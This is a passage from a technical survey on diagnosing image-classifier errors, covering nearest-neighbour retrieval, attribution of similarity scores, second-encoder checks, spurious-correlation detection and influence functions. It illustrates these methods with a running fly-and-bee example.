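Suppose a network has three layers and the method retrieves ten neighbours at each. For the fly on the flower, the neighbours are six flies and four bees at the early layer, four flies and six bees at the middle layer, and ten bees at the last layer. The nonconformity of "bee" is 6 + 4 + 0 = 10, and that of "fly" is 4 + 6 + 10 = 20. If 12 of 100 held-out images have a nonconformity of at least 10 and only one reaches 20, the method predicts "bee" with a confidence of 0.99 and a credibility of 0.12. The credibility is low because the picture fits "bee" worse than most held-out images fit their correct labels, but the confidence is high because "fly" has even less support.

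Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, using 75 neighbours per layer. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the networks' accuracy. When they gave the digit network pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the probability the network assigned to its chosen class averaged 33%. When they gave the house-number network photographs of animals and vehicles, the averages were 15% for credibility and 52% for the network's probability. Low credibility could therefore help identify kinds of object that are absent from the training data.

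High credibility can help find label errors. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images where the method strongly supported a class other than the recorded one. These included a handwritten 4 recorded as a 9 and a house number 5 recorded as a 1. They found no such errors among the traffic signs.

The score is less useful for separating look-alike errors from learned-bias errors. The fly on the flower and the hoverfly on the wall could have neighbours with the same labels at every layer, and so the same credibility. The lists of neighbours at each layer might seem more promising, because they show where the labels change from "fly" to "bee". Papernot and McDaniel argue that whenever a network makes an error, some layer must have moved the image from the correct class towards the wrong one.

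Their evidence for this comes mainly from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause an error. In early layers, the nearest neighbours of these images often still belonged to the original class. For digits altered by one attack, the network classified 0.7% correctly and the neighbour method 94.4%. The gain was much smaller for some other attacks, such as one on traffic signs where accuracy rose from 6.5% to 13.6%.

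Natural errors need not follow this pattern. An adversarial example starts as a picture that the network classified correctly, so its early-layer neighbours can reveal the original class. A photo of a fly on a yellow flower may have bees on yellow flowers as its neighbours from the first layer on, because of its colours. If the neighbours' labels do change at some layer, the change shows where the error arose but not which feature caused it.

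### The basketball photograph

Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate a bias that Stock and Cissé had reported. A ResNet trained on ImageNet had given the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium, and the concern was that the network associated basketball with dark skin.

Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten training images from the predicted class that were nearest at the last hidden layer. All ten showed basketball players, seven black and three white. The ball in these pictures was similar in colour to Obama's football and was also in the air, often near the top of the frame. Many of the players also held their arms like Obama and wore white, as he did. Papernot and McDaniel suggested that the ball might have been an important factor.

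They then cropped the football out of the photograph, and the prediction changed to "racket". The nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players against a green background like the photograph's. Many were dressed in white and had a hand in the air.

The crop is stronger evidence than either set of neighbours. Obama was still in the picture, so his skin colour was not enough by itself to produce "basketball". But the error may have needed both the ball and his skin colour, just as the error on the faintly banded hoverfly needed two causes. Papernot and McDaniel conclude that the ball contributed in addition to skin colour, but they changed only the framing, so their experiment doesn't show whether skin colour contributed. Nor does the fact that seven of the ten neighbours show black players, because the paper does not report what share of all the basketball pictures do.

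Even the ball's role has two possible explanations. If the network mistook the football for a basketball because of its colour and shape, this was close to a look-alike error. If the network had learned to associate "basketball" with any object in the air above a raised arm, it was a learned-bias error. Cropping removed both the ball's appearance and its position. Putting a ball of another colour in the same place would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

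### Comparing contributions to the score

Ordinary distances ignore the head's weights, so Caicedo and colleagues' method, NObSP, compares images by how much each entry of the embedding adds to or subtracts from the predicted class's score. It estimates these contributions for each image, correcting for overlap between entries to avoid counting the same information twice, and uses them in place of the embedding to search for neighbours.

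Caicedo and colleagues compared the two kinds of list using ResNet-18 and TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. They searched 100,000 training images for the eight nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 held-out images. Their main measure was neighbourhood purity, the share of the $K$ neighbours whose true class $y^{(i)}$ matches the class $\hat y$ that the network predicted for the image in question:

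$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,y^{(i)} = \hat y\,\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Average purity was 0.713 with contributions and 0.654 with raw embeddings, and the medians were 1.000 and 0.875.

It's unclear whether these averages measure how often neighbours match an image's predicted class or its true class. By the formula, a misclassified image whose neighbours all belong to the wrongly predicted class has a purity of 1. But Caicedo and colleagues explain that misclassified images lower the average because their neighbours come from the wrong class, which would be true only if purity counted matches with the true class. A ResNet-18 in the same study classified 75.9% of held-out TinyImageNet images correctly. If every neighbour belonged to the predicted class, purity would average about 0.76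 when measured against the true class and exactly 1 by the formula. An average of 0.713 could therefore mean that the neighbours nearly always belong to the predicted class, or that they do so only about 71% of the time.

The difference matters for the study's most informative error, in which the network labelled a picket fence "space heater" with probability 0.90. The four nearest neighbours by contributions were all space heaters, whose grids resemble the slats of a fence. Two of the four nearest by raw embeddings were picket fences. Under the formula, purity is 1 for the contributions list and at most 0.5 for the raw embeddings list. If purity instead counts matches with the true class, the values are 0 and 0.5.

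Caicedo and colleagues conclude that searching by contributions can reinforce a confident error by retrieving consistent evidence for the wrong class, while raw embeddings may preserve some of the ambiguity. This is expected, because the contribution search is built around the predicted class, which someone investigating an error already knows. The mixed list shows that the network also represented the picture as similar to some real fences.

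The space heaters suggest a look-alike error, since the resemblance seems to involve the fence itself and not its surroundings. But the study did not test whether altering the slats changed the prediction. ResNet-18 is also a small and fairly old network, so the purity figures may not apply to newer ones.

The study also compares the lists for correct predictions. The nearest neighbours of a camel image included African elephants when found with raw embeddings, but were all camels when found with contributions. For a poncho image, the raw embeddings returned some vestments and fur coats. These contrasts are probably larger than usual, because Caicedo and colleagues chose such examples from images whose raw-embedding neighbours had mixed labels.

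A final example shows that a list can suggest the wrong cause. The network labelled a picture "seashore" although its recorded label was "rugby ball", and both searches returned mostly beach scenes. Caicedo and colleagues suggest a label error, partly because neither list contained anything related to rugby. But a correctly labelled rugby ball on a beach could produce the same lists if the network relied on the sand and sea. Someone would have to look at the picture itself to tell whether it contains a ball, because the neighbours don't show this.

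### Neighbours among other errors

It's also possible to look for pictures that went wrong in a similar way. Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, compared images by the parts of the network that seemed most responsible for each error. They used the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, which is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. For each filter $k$ in a convolutional network, they measured how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ was to the filter's weights $\theta_i$, averaged over the set of weights $\alpha_k$ that belong to it:

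$$\bar s_k = \frac{1}{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i\in\alpha_k}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|, \qquad \hat s_k = \frac{\bar s_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the average and standard deviation of $\bar s_k$ over a held-out set of images. Subtracting the average matters because some filters, especially early ones, strongly affect the loss for almost every image. The standardized values form the image's parameter-saliency profile, which highlights filters that are unusually important for that image. Two images are neighbours if their profiles have high cosine similarity.

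Unlike the other searches, this one needs the true label, because the loss depends on it. It also needs a pool of images from outside the training set, because a well-trained network has almost no loss left to reduce on its training images. Levin and colleagues used held-out images.

The neighbours of an error were mostly other errors on the same pair of classes, in either direction. For example, the neighbours of a Great Pyrenees that the network had labelled "kuvasz", another large white dog, were more Great Pyrenees labelled "kuvasz" or kuvaszes labelled "Great Pyrenees". In another set, the network had confused beagles with basset hounds. These pictures showed the dogs from above or left out their legs, and leg length is a major difference between the breeds.

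The dogs show how this kind of neighbour could help with diagnosis. The misclassified dogs' legs were not visible, so the model lacked a core feature that distinguishes beagles from basset hounds. This suggests a look-alike error made worse by the camera angle. But Levin and colleagues noticed the missing legs by looking at a few pictures, and did not report how often the legs are also hidden in correctly classified images of the two breeds.

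They tested whether the profiles identify filters that matter. Switching off about 30 of the highest-ranked filters corrected 12% of ResNet-50's errors on held-out ImageNet pictures, more than switching off the same number of random filters. They also used a single misclassified image to adjust at most 1% of the filters. Adjusting the highest-ranked filters corrected more of that image's ten nearest neighbours than adjusting random or low-ranked ones, even though the neighbours came from a separate test set.

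Levin and colleagues take this as evidence that the network misclassifies the neighbours for similar reasons. The result supports their choice of filters better than their choice of neighbours, because the experiment compared different filters on the same neighbours. A stronger test would compare the neighbours with other errors on the same pair of classes. If adjusting the network on one Great Pyrenees corrected its neighbours no more often than it corrected other Great Pyrenees labelled "kuvasz", the shared reason might just be that the network confuses the two breeds. For the fly on the flower, a list of other flies labelled "bee" would be useful only if it ranked flies on flowers above banded hoverflies.

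The search also retrieved different errors depending on the depth of the filters. When Levin and colleagues used only the early filters of VGG-19, another convolutional network, the neighbours shared basic properties such as overall colour. With the later filters, they shared more abstract similarities.

### When the neighbours share a setting

In an appendix, Wiles and colleagues make the most direct attempt to diagnose individual errors from neighbours. They took generated images that a vision transformer had misclassified and retrieved the ten nearest ImageNet training images for each, using cosine similarity at the second-to-last layer. They then retrieved the ten nearest from the true class. The transformer was fairly accurate, classifying 82.7% of ImageNet's held-out images correctly.

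They describe three errors:

| True class | Predicted class | Ten nearest training images | Shared setting, missing from the ten nearest of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Snail | All snails | Human skin and grass |
| Cabbage butterfly | Barn spider | Barn spiders and black and gold garden spiders | White net |
| Flagpole | Ski | All skis | Snow and blue sky |

Wiles and colleagues conclude that the network had learned spurious correlations between these settings and the predicted classes, and that these correlations likely caused the errors. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and comparing the two lists makes it more specific than the predicted label alone would. However, the conclusion also needs a base rate for the setting and a test of what happens without the setting.

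The base rate is how often the setting appears in the class as a whole. Most photographs of skis probably include snow, so ten skis picked at random might look much like the ten nearest neighbours. An invented example for the fly on the flower shows how much this matters. Suppose nine of its ten nearest bees are on flowers. The table gives the chance of finding at least nine in a random sample of ten bees:

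| Share of all training bees on flowers | Average number in a random ten | Chance of nine or more |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | about 1 in 7,000 |
| 60% | 6 | about 5% |
| 85% | 8.5 | about 54% |

If 85% of the bees are on flowers, the neighbours add almost no information, but if only 30% are, the search is clearly selecting for flowers or something that goes with them, such as a blurred green background. These chances are only a rough guide, because neighbours can include near-identical pictures of the same scene, which shouldn't count as separate evidence.

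The flower may still have caused the error even if most bees in the training data are on flowers, because a network can learn to rely on flowers for exactly that reason. The neighbours would then look like a random sample of bee images despite the strong spurious cue, so they could neither support nor refute the explanation.

The true class also needs a base rate. None of the ten nearest mushroom pictures showed a hand, but a typical ImageNet class has over a thousand training pictures. The training set may have few or no pictures of mushrooms in hands, or such pictures may exist but sit further away in the embedding, perhaps because the mushrooms in them look different. Counting hands in a large random sample of mushroom pictures would help to decide between these explanations.

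An investigator could also compare the error with flies on flowers that the network labels correctly, retrieving the nearest training images of bees for each. If those bees are also mostly on flowers, a match in setting is normal for flies on flowers and does not explain why the network misclassified this one. The difference might be the insect's body, the size of the flower or the quality of the picture.

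Even a setting that is far more common among the neighbours than in the class may not have affected the prediction, because the head may give it similar weights for both classes. The object's shape might also have contributed, since a small rounded mushroom can resemble a snail's shell, and a flagpole is long and thin like skis. This would be easy to overlook when every neighbouring picture contains a hand or snow.

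To test removal on the mushroom image, one would replace the hand with soil and leave the mushroom unchanged. If the prediction changed to "mushroom", and replacing an equally large area elsewhere had no such effect, the hand would be a much more likely cause. If the prediction stayed "snail", the next step would be to alter only the mushroom's shape, and then to alter the shape and replace the hand together, since either might be enough on its own to produce the error. Wiles and colleagues compared generated flies with and without flowers, but report no comparable test for the mushroom, the butterfly or the flagpole.

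## Finding out what makes two images neighbours

When the nearest training images of a misclassified mushroom all show snails on human skin, the list doesn't reveal whether the skin or the rounded shells made them neighbours. Several methods address this by dividing the similarity score between parts of the two images. Another approach is to check the match against a second measure of similarity, taken from a different network, a class hierarchy or a human rater.

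### Splitting a similarity score into pairs of patches

Many convolutional networks make the simplest calculation easy, because their embedding is an average. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer computes 2,048 numbers for each square of a 7 by 7 grid over the picture, and averaging these 49 lists gives the embedding. Let $z_a$ be the list for patch $a$ of one picture, $z'_b$ the list for patch $b$ of the other, and $P$ the number of patches in each. The dot product of the two embeddings is then a sum over pairs of patches:

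$$h\cdot h' = \Bigl(\frac{1}{P}\sum_a z_a\Bigr)\cdot\Bigl(\frac{1}{P}\sum_b z'_b\Bigr) = \frac{1}{P^2}\sum_a\sum_b z_a\cdot z'_b$$

For ResNet-50, the sum has 49 × 49 = 2,401 terms. Cosine similarity divides every term by the same two vector lengths, so each pair's share of the total stays the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each picture has only two patches, one on the insect and one on the petals. Each patch has two entries, for how bee-like the body is and how much flower there is. The table gives the dot product of each patch of the misclassified fly's picture with each patch of its nearest neighbour, a bee on a flower:

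| | Bee patch (3, 1) | Petal patch (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Fly patch (1, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Petal patch (0, 3) | 3 | 9 |

The four products add up to 19, and dividing by 4 gives 4.75, which is also the dot product of the averaged embeddings, (0.5, 2) and (1.5, 2). The two petal patches together contribute 47% of the similarity and the two insects only 21%, so the flower seems to matter more than the animal.

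The flower matters even more than these shares suggest. Later layers combine information from a wide area, so a patch's list also describes its surroundings, which is why the insect patches have a flower entry of 1. If we count by entry instead of by patch, the flower supplies 16 of the 19 units, or 84%. We can't count this way for a real network, because its entries have no names.

Because similarity ignores the head's weights, it's worth splitting the score gap between the predicted class $p$ and the true class $t$ in the same way:

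$$s_p-s_t = \frac{1}{P}\sum_a (w_p-w_t)\cdot z_a + (b_p-b_t)$$

If the head gave the flower entry equal weights for "bee" and "fly", the flower would account for 84% of the similarity between the images but none of the gap between the "bee" and "fly" scores.

An investigator can also use the patch lists to search by region. They can average only the patches on the insect and look up the nearest training images, then do the same with the remaining patches. If the insect's patches retrieve flies and the others retrieve bees, the flower becomes a more likely cause. If the insect's patches retrieve bees, the result is harder to interpret, because those patches may contain information about the petals around them. Cropping the photograph before computing the embedding avoids this problem, but the network may respond oddly to a tightly cropped picture.

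### Tracing a match back to pixels and properties

A 7 by 7 grid is coarse, so a small insect may share its patch with a petal. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces BiLRP, which divides the similarity score of two images among pairs of pixels, one from each image. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a number computed by a network among the units of the layer below, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. This is repeated layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

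BiLRP does this for every entry $m$ of the embedding, in both pictures. If $R_{km}$ is the amount of entry $m$ that unit $k$ has received, a unit $j$ in the layer below receives

$$R_{jm} = \sum_k R_{km}\,\frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_l c_{lk}}, \qquad c_{jk} = \rho(w_{jk})\,a_j$$

The fraction is unit $j$'s share of what the whole lower layer contributed to unit $k$. Each contribution $c_{jk}$ is the activity $a_j$ of unit $j$ times the weight $w_{jk}$ of its connection to unit $k$, and the function $\rho$ can give positive weights more influence. Once both pictures have pixel values, BiLRP multiplies them and adds up over the entries:

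$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m R_{im}\,R'_{i'm}$$

A pair of pixels, $i$ in one picture and $i'$ in the other, gets a high value if both contributed to the same entries. Two 224 by 224 pictures have about 50,000 pixels each, which makes about 2.5 billion pairs, so researchers add up the values over larger regions. *Historical insights at scale* used BiLRP to compare early modern astronomical tables and added up the values over squares of 15 by 15 pixels.

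Eberle and colleagues prove that the values add up exactly to the similarity score if every layer is of a common type and adds no constants. Most image classifiers do add constants, so the proof doesn't cover them. A more basic limit is that the method essentially replaces the network's calculations with a linear approximation around a reference input, as *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains. So even if a map assigns most of the similarity to the sky, removing the sky might not remove the match.

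Masking tests this more directly and doesn't require access to the network's internal calculations. In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) hid parts of one picture and measured how far its similarity to another fell. The regions whose removal lowers the similarity most get the highest values in a saliency map, which highlights the important areas.

They found that masking only one of the pictures was generally better. Suppose two garments count as similar if both have a special button or both lack one. Hiding the button in one picture lowers the similarity, but hiding it in both restores it, so masking both pictures gives conflicting results about the button. Hiding the bands on both a hoverfly and a bee could cause the same problem.

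A saliency map shows which part of an image makes it match another, but not which property of that part matters. If the map highlights the insect, the match could be due to its bands, fur or colour. Plummer and colleagues therefore added a named attribute, such as "striped" or "golden", to each map. They ranked the attributes by how likely each was to be present, how well its location matched the saliency map, and how much it influenced the similarity model in general.

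The chosen attribute was tested by replacing the picture with similar ones that lacked it. On a collection of animal photographs, this lowered similarity by 24.1%, compared with 8.5% for a randomly chosen attribute. When attributes were ranked only by their general influence, ignoring the particular pair, the drop was still 22.0%. Most of the improvement over a random choice therefore came from knowing which attributes the model usually relies on, but someone investigating a single error needs to know which one mattered for that picture.

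Saliency maps can also mislead people. Plummer and colleagues asked volunteers to guess which of two pictures the model rated as a better match for a third. On fashion photographs, maps lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 56.7%, even though all the volunteers who saw them called them helpful. On animal photographs, maps raised accuracy from 42.0% to 53.8%. The study was small, with one to four answers per question, so neither change is very certain.

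### Matching corresponding parts

A classifier can compare parts of images from the start, instead of matching whole images and explaining the match afterwards. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) begins with a simple classifier that gives each picture the most common label among its 20 nearest training images, measured by cosine similarity between ResNet-50 embeddings. It labelled a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, as "parachute" because the picture resembled parachute scenes with clouds and blue sky.

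They then built two classifiers that take the 50 nearest images and put them in a new order, using only five pairs of patches per image:

- EMD-Corr uses the earth mover's distance, the lowest total cost of moving weight from the patches of one picture to those of the other, where moving it between unlike patches costs more. It keeps the five pairs that exchange the most weight.
- CHM-Corr uses a separate network to find the counterpart of each patch in the other picture. It discards patches that have little in common with the other picture as a whole, then adds up the cosine similarities of the five best remaining pairs.

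Both then choose the most common label among the top 20 images in the new order. CHM-Corr labelled the ibex correctly, matching it to other ibexes mostly by features of the animal.

This suggests that the sky caused the whole-image match. But it was the nearest-neighbour classifier that misclassified the photograph, and the example doesn't show how ResNet-50's own head would have classified it. Re-ranking also depends on there being ibexes among the 50 nearest images. In a network close to neural collapse, all 50 might be parachutes, and reordering them couldn't correct the answer.

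Nguyen and colleagues compared the classifiers on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on several unusual collections. ImageNet-R contains mostly artworks, and ImageNet Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. DAmageNet contains pictures altered to fool classifiers, and the pictures in Adversarial Patch have an added sticker designed to produce the answer "toaster". CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

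| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | Whole-image neighbours | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| DAmageNet | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| Adversarial Patch | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |
| CUB, embeddings learned from ImageNet | not tested | 54.72 | 60.29 | 53.65 |
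| CUB, embeddings learned from nature photographs | 85.83 | 85.46 | 84.98 | 83.27 |

Compared with ResNet-50, the part-matching classifiers lost 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and gained 1.3 to 4.8 on the four unusual versions. Most of the gain on Adversarial Patch came from using whole-image neighbours. Classifying by these neighbours was already 4.26 points more accurate than ResNet-50, and re-ranking them by matching parts added at most 0.56. Re-ranking helped most on birds, where it raised EMD-Corr's accuracy by 5.57 points with embeddings that had not been trained on specialised nature photographs. With embeddings that had, re-ranking slightly reduced accuracy.

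A smaller test on 5,000 pictures from ObjectNet, a collection designed to avoid familiar backgrounds and viewpoints, is closer to the ibex problem. Whole-image neighbours gave the right answer 34.80% of the time. Matching parts with EMD-Corr raised this to 36.56%, about the same as the ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, at 36.54%.

Despite these modest gains in average accuracy, comparing the two neighbour lists can still help with diagnosis. It matters more whether the matched parts lie on the object. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on birds by replacing CHM-Corr's automatically chosen patches with five body parts that experts had marked, such as the beak and tail. Accuracy fell from 83.27% to about 81.5%, and using 15 marked points raised it only to 82.27%. They conclude that the automatically chosen patches don't necessarily cover the bird. The investigator therefore has to check where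 the matches fall. If the fly on the flower matched bees through five pairs of petal patches, this would be evidence of a spurious cue, even though the classifier compares "parts". In a user study with these classifiers, displaying the matched patches helped people reject wrong bird identifications.

### Comparing the match with a second yardstick

All of these methods explain similarity as the network measures it. An investigator can also check whether the picture is close to the predicted class by another measure, for example by using a second encoder (a network that turns pictures into embeddings) trained on different data. If the second encoder also places the fly near bees, the insect may really look like a bee. If it places the fly near other flies, the similarity may be peculiar to the first network.

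Neither result is conclusive. The second encoder may have learned the same connection between bees and flowers, or it may be better at telling insects apart. An encoder trained on thousands of hoverfly pictures could place the hoverfly on the wall near flies even though the original error was a look-alike error.

Unlike an encoder, people can follow an instruction to judge the animal and ignore the flower. If raters who see only the insect also mistake it for a bee, it becomes more plausible that the network made its error because the insect looks like one. If they don't, the network may still have responded to a real property of the insect that people consider unimportant, such as fine texture.

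A class hierarchy offers a yardstick that no photograph can bias. Bykov, Kopf and Höhne (2023), in *Finding Spurious Correlations with Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis*, used one to look for pairs of classes that are alike in the network but not in meaning. They measured meaning with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. If two classes lie $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ steps from the top, and their closest shared category lies $\ell_{ij}$ steps from the top, their distance in meaning is

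$$d_{\text{meaning}} = 1-\frac{2\,\ell_{ij}}{\ell_i+\ell_j}$$

For two classes ten steps down, the distance is 0.2 if their paths separate after eight steps and 0.8 if they separate after two.

To measure likeness in the network, they divided 50,000 pictures into ten blocks and took the highest-scoring picture for each class from each block. Two classes are close if the ten pictures that most strongly activate one also activate the other. Each pair then gets a contrast score:

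$$\text{contrast} = \text{rank}(d_{\text{meaning}})-\text{rank}(d_{\text{network}})$$

Each rank runs from 0 for the closest pairs to 1 for the most distant. A pair that is more distant in meaning than 90% of pairs, but more distant in the network than only 1%, scores 0.89.

Bykov and colleagues tested the score on a known bias. Networks' outputs for some ImageNet classes, such as "carton" and "apron", respond to Chinese watermarks that appear in those classes' training pictures. The two networks tested had 210 and 231 pairs of such outputs among 499,500. After restricting the list to pairs that were very alike in the network, they found 52 and 42 of the known pairs among the 10,000 with the highest contrast. A random 10,000 pairs would include four or five. That is still a long list to check by hand, and for one network, DenseNet-161, none of the known pairs were among the first 1,000.

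They also inspected 1,000 high-contrast pairs from DenseNet-161 and attributed 32% to objects that often appear together, 12.3% to shared backgrounds and 2.6% to artefacts such as watermarks. "Snowmobile", "ski" and "shovel" had snow in common. "Diaper" and "rocking chair" had young children in common, and adding a child to a picture of a chair moved the prediction towards "rocking chair". Many of the other pairs did look alike, such as "snow leopard" and "crossword puzzle", which both have black-and-white patterns.

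A large distance in meaning is therefore a reason to suspect a spurious cue, but roughly half of these pairs had another explanation. The picket fence that a network labelled "space heater" would look suspicious by this measure, yet its slats resemble a heater's grid. The measure can also miss a spurious cue. Flies and bees are close in meaning, so their contrast score would stay low even if the network connected them only through flowers. Because the method compares whole classes, it can suggest a cue to look for in a misclassified picture but can't show that the cue caused that error.

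### When the second encoder has the same bias

Many encoders learn without class labels, but this does not necessarily protect them from a classifier's biases. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to find out what such encoders treat as similar. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

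PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images, gave pairs of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients a high similarity because both had text-like annotations. A classifier built on its embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy, but wrongly labelled 10 of the 25 COVID-negative scans from one of the two sources as positive (40%, though the small sample makes the exact rate uncertain). It classified all the scans from the other source correctly. An investigator who used PubMedCLIP to check one of the ten errors might well find that the scan had a high similarity to COVID-19 cases, because of the annotations.

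Kauffmann and colleagues also tested three general encoders. CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which learn to match altered versions of the same picture, relied on the truck instead. In pictures of fish, all three responded to the people rather than the fish.

They then measured how classifiers built on these embeddings performed when the cue no longer helped. For trucks, they added a logo to every picture. For fish, they kept only pictures with people and balanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with an ordinary labelled classifier for comparison:

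| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and barely affected the others, which fits the BiLRP maps. The fish results are less clear. The ordinary classifier also lost 2 points, perhaps because pictures with people are harder. SimCLR's loss of 3.6 points is therefore only slightly larger than expected, while BarlowTwins lost 7.5.

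Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these biases largely to the training methods. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match two crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre is often enough to match them. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text and faces help to identify the right caption. An encoder trained on different pictures can therefore still have the same biases.

Two measures of image similarity could share a bias. Bykov and colleagues found that DenseNet-161 connected "reel" with "coho", a kind of salmon, through pictures of fishermen, and that it confidently gave a fish label to a picture of a fisherman with no fish. An encoder that responds to people would probably also place such a picture near pictures of salmon. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Paduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) reports that spurious features carry over between diverse state-of-the-art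 models, so a newer encoder may not avoid the problem.

Encoders trained differently are a better choice, since CLIP and SimCLR at least disagreed about the garbage trucks. Agreement is also stronger evidence after the investigator has removed the suspected cue. If a second encoder still places the fly near bees without its flower, the flower can't be the reason.

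## Tracing an error to the training images that caused it

A training image can closely resemble a misclassified picture without having contributed to the error. A neighbour search finds the training images whose embeddings in the finished network are closest to the picture's, but the network might have computed almost the same embeddings if any one of those images had been left out of training. To find out whether a photograph of a bee on a flower contributed to the fly's wrong label, one would have to remove it from the training set, retrain the network and check whether the fly's label changes.

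The influence of a training image $z$ on a test picture is the change in the test picture's loss after such a removal:

$$\text{influence}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network trained on the full training set, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for those of a network retrained without $z$. A positive value means that removing $z$ increases the loss, so $z$ was helpful, and a negative value means that $z$ was harmful.

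Whether a training image counts as harmful or helpful for a misclassified picture depends on which label is used in the loss. If a fly is misclassified as a bee, the images that contributed to the error are harmful under the true label, "fly", and helpful under the predicted label, "bee", because they support the network's answer. With more than two classes, the list of images harmful to "fly" can differ from the list helpful to "bee", since an image may harm "fly" by making "moth" more likely without making "bee" more likely.

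Computing each training image's influence directly requires retraining the model once per image, or over a million times for ImageNet. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this is usually infeasible, so researchers estimate influence instead.

### Estimating a removal without retraining

The best-known estimate, the influence function, comes from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern image classifiers. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training images, and suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise it. Now give one image $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, the slope of the total loss is again zero:

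$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, the weights barely move, so a straight line approximates the change in slope well. Since $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero, this leaves

$$H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

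The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of $R$ and describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting change in the weights by the slope of the test loss gives the estimate:

$$\text{influence}(z, z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

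Koh and Liang use logistic regression, a simple two-class linear classifier, to explain how this differs from a neighbour search. With labels $y$ coded as +1 and −1, and $\sigma$ the function that turns a score into a probability, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\;y_{\text{test}}\,y\;\,\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\,\theta\cdot x_{\text{test}})\;\,\sigma(-y\,\theta\cdot x)\;\,x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x$$

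A neighbour search by dot product would use only $x_{\text{test}}\cdot x$. The factor $\sigma(-y\,\theta\cdot x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label for the training image. It is close to zero for an image the model fits easily, so such an image has little influence however similar it is to the test image. Because of the factor $H^{-1}$, an image has more influence if it moves the weights in a direction that hardly affects the loss on the other training images.

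These factors can reverse the sign of an image's effect. In a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, leaving out $H^{-1}$ made every training 7 appear helpful for classifying a test 7, because pixel values are never negative. Under the full formula, many training 7s were harmful. One was so different from the test digit in the model's representation that training on it lowered the predicted probability that the test digit was a 7.

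Koh and Liang checked the estimate on a misclassified digit from a dataset of all ten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, retraining a logistic regression model each time, and the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. They repeated the comparison on a convolutional network for the 100 most influential images, but continued training from the finished weights instead of retraining from scratch. This is an easier test for a formula that assumes the weights barely change.

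The formula is slow to compute mainly because $H$ has $p^2$ entries for a network with $p$ weights. Koh and Liang avoid computing $H$ in full. For each test image, they approximate $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ once by repeated multiplication, then take one dot product per training image. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) still needed about 13 minutes per test image on CIFAR-10, even though they applied the formula only to the last layer.

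### Comparing gradients

Leaving out the Hessian makes the calculation simpler and changes the question. A training step of size $\eta$ on image $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z)$, which changes the test loss by about

$$-\eta\;\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

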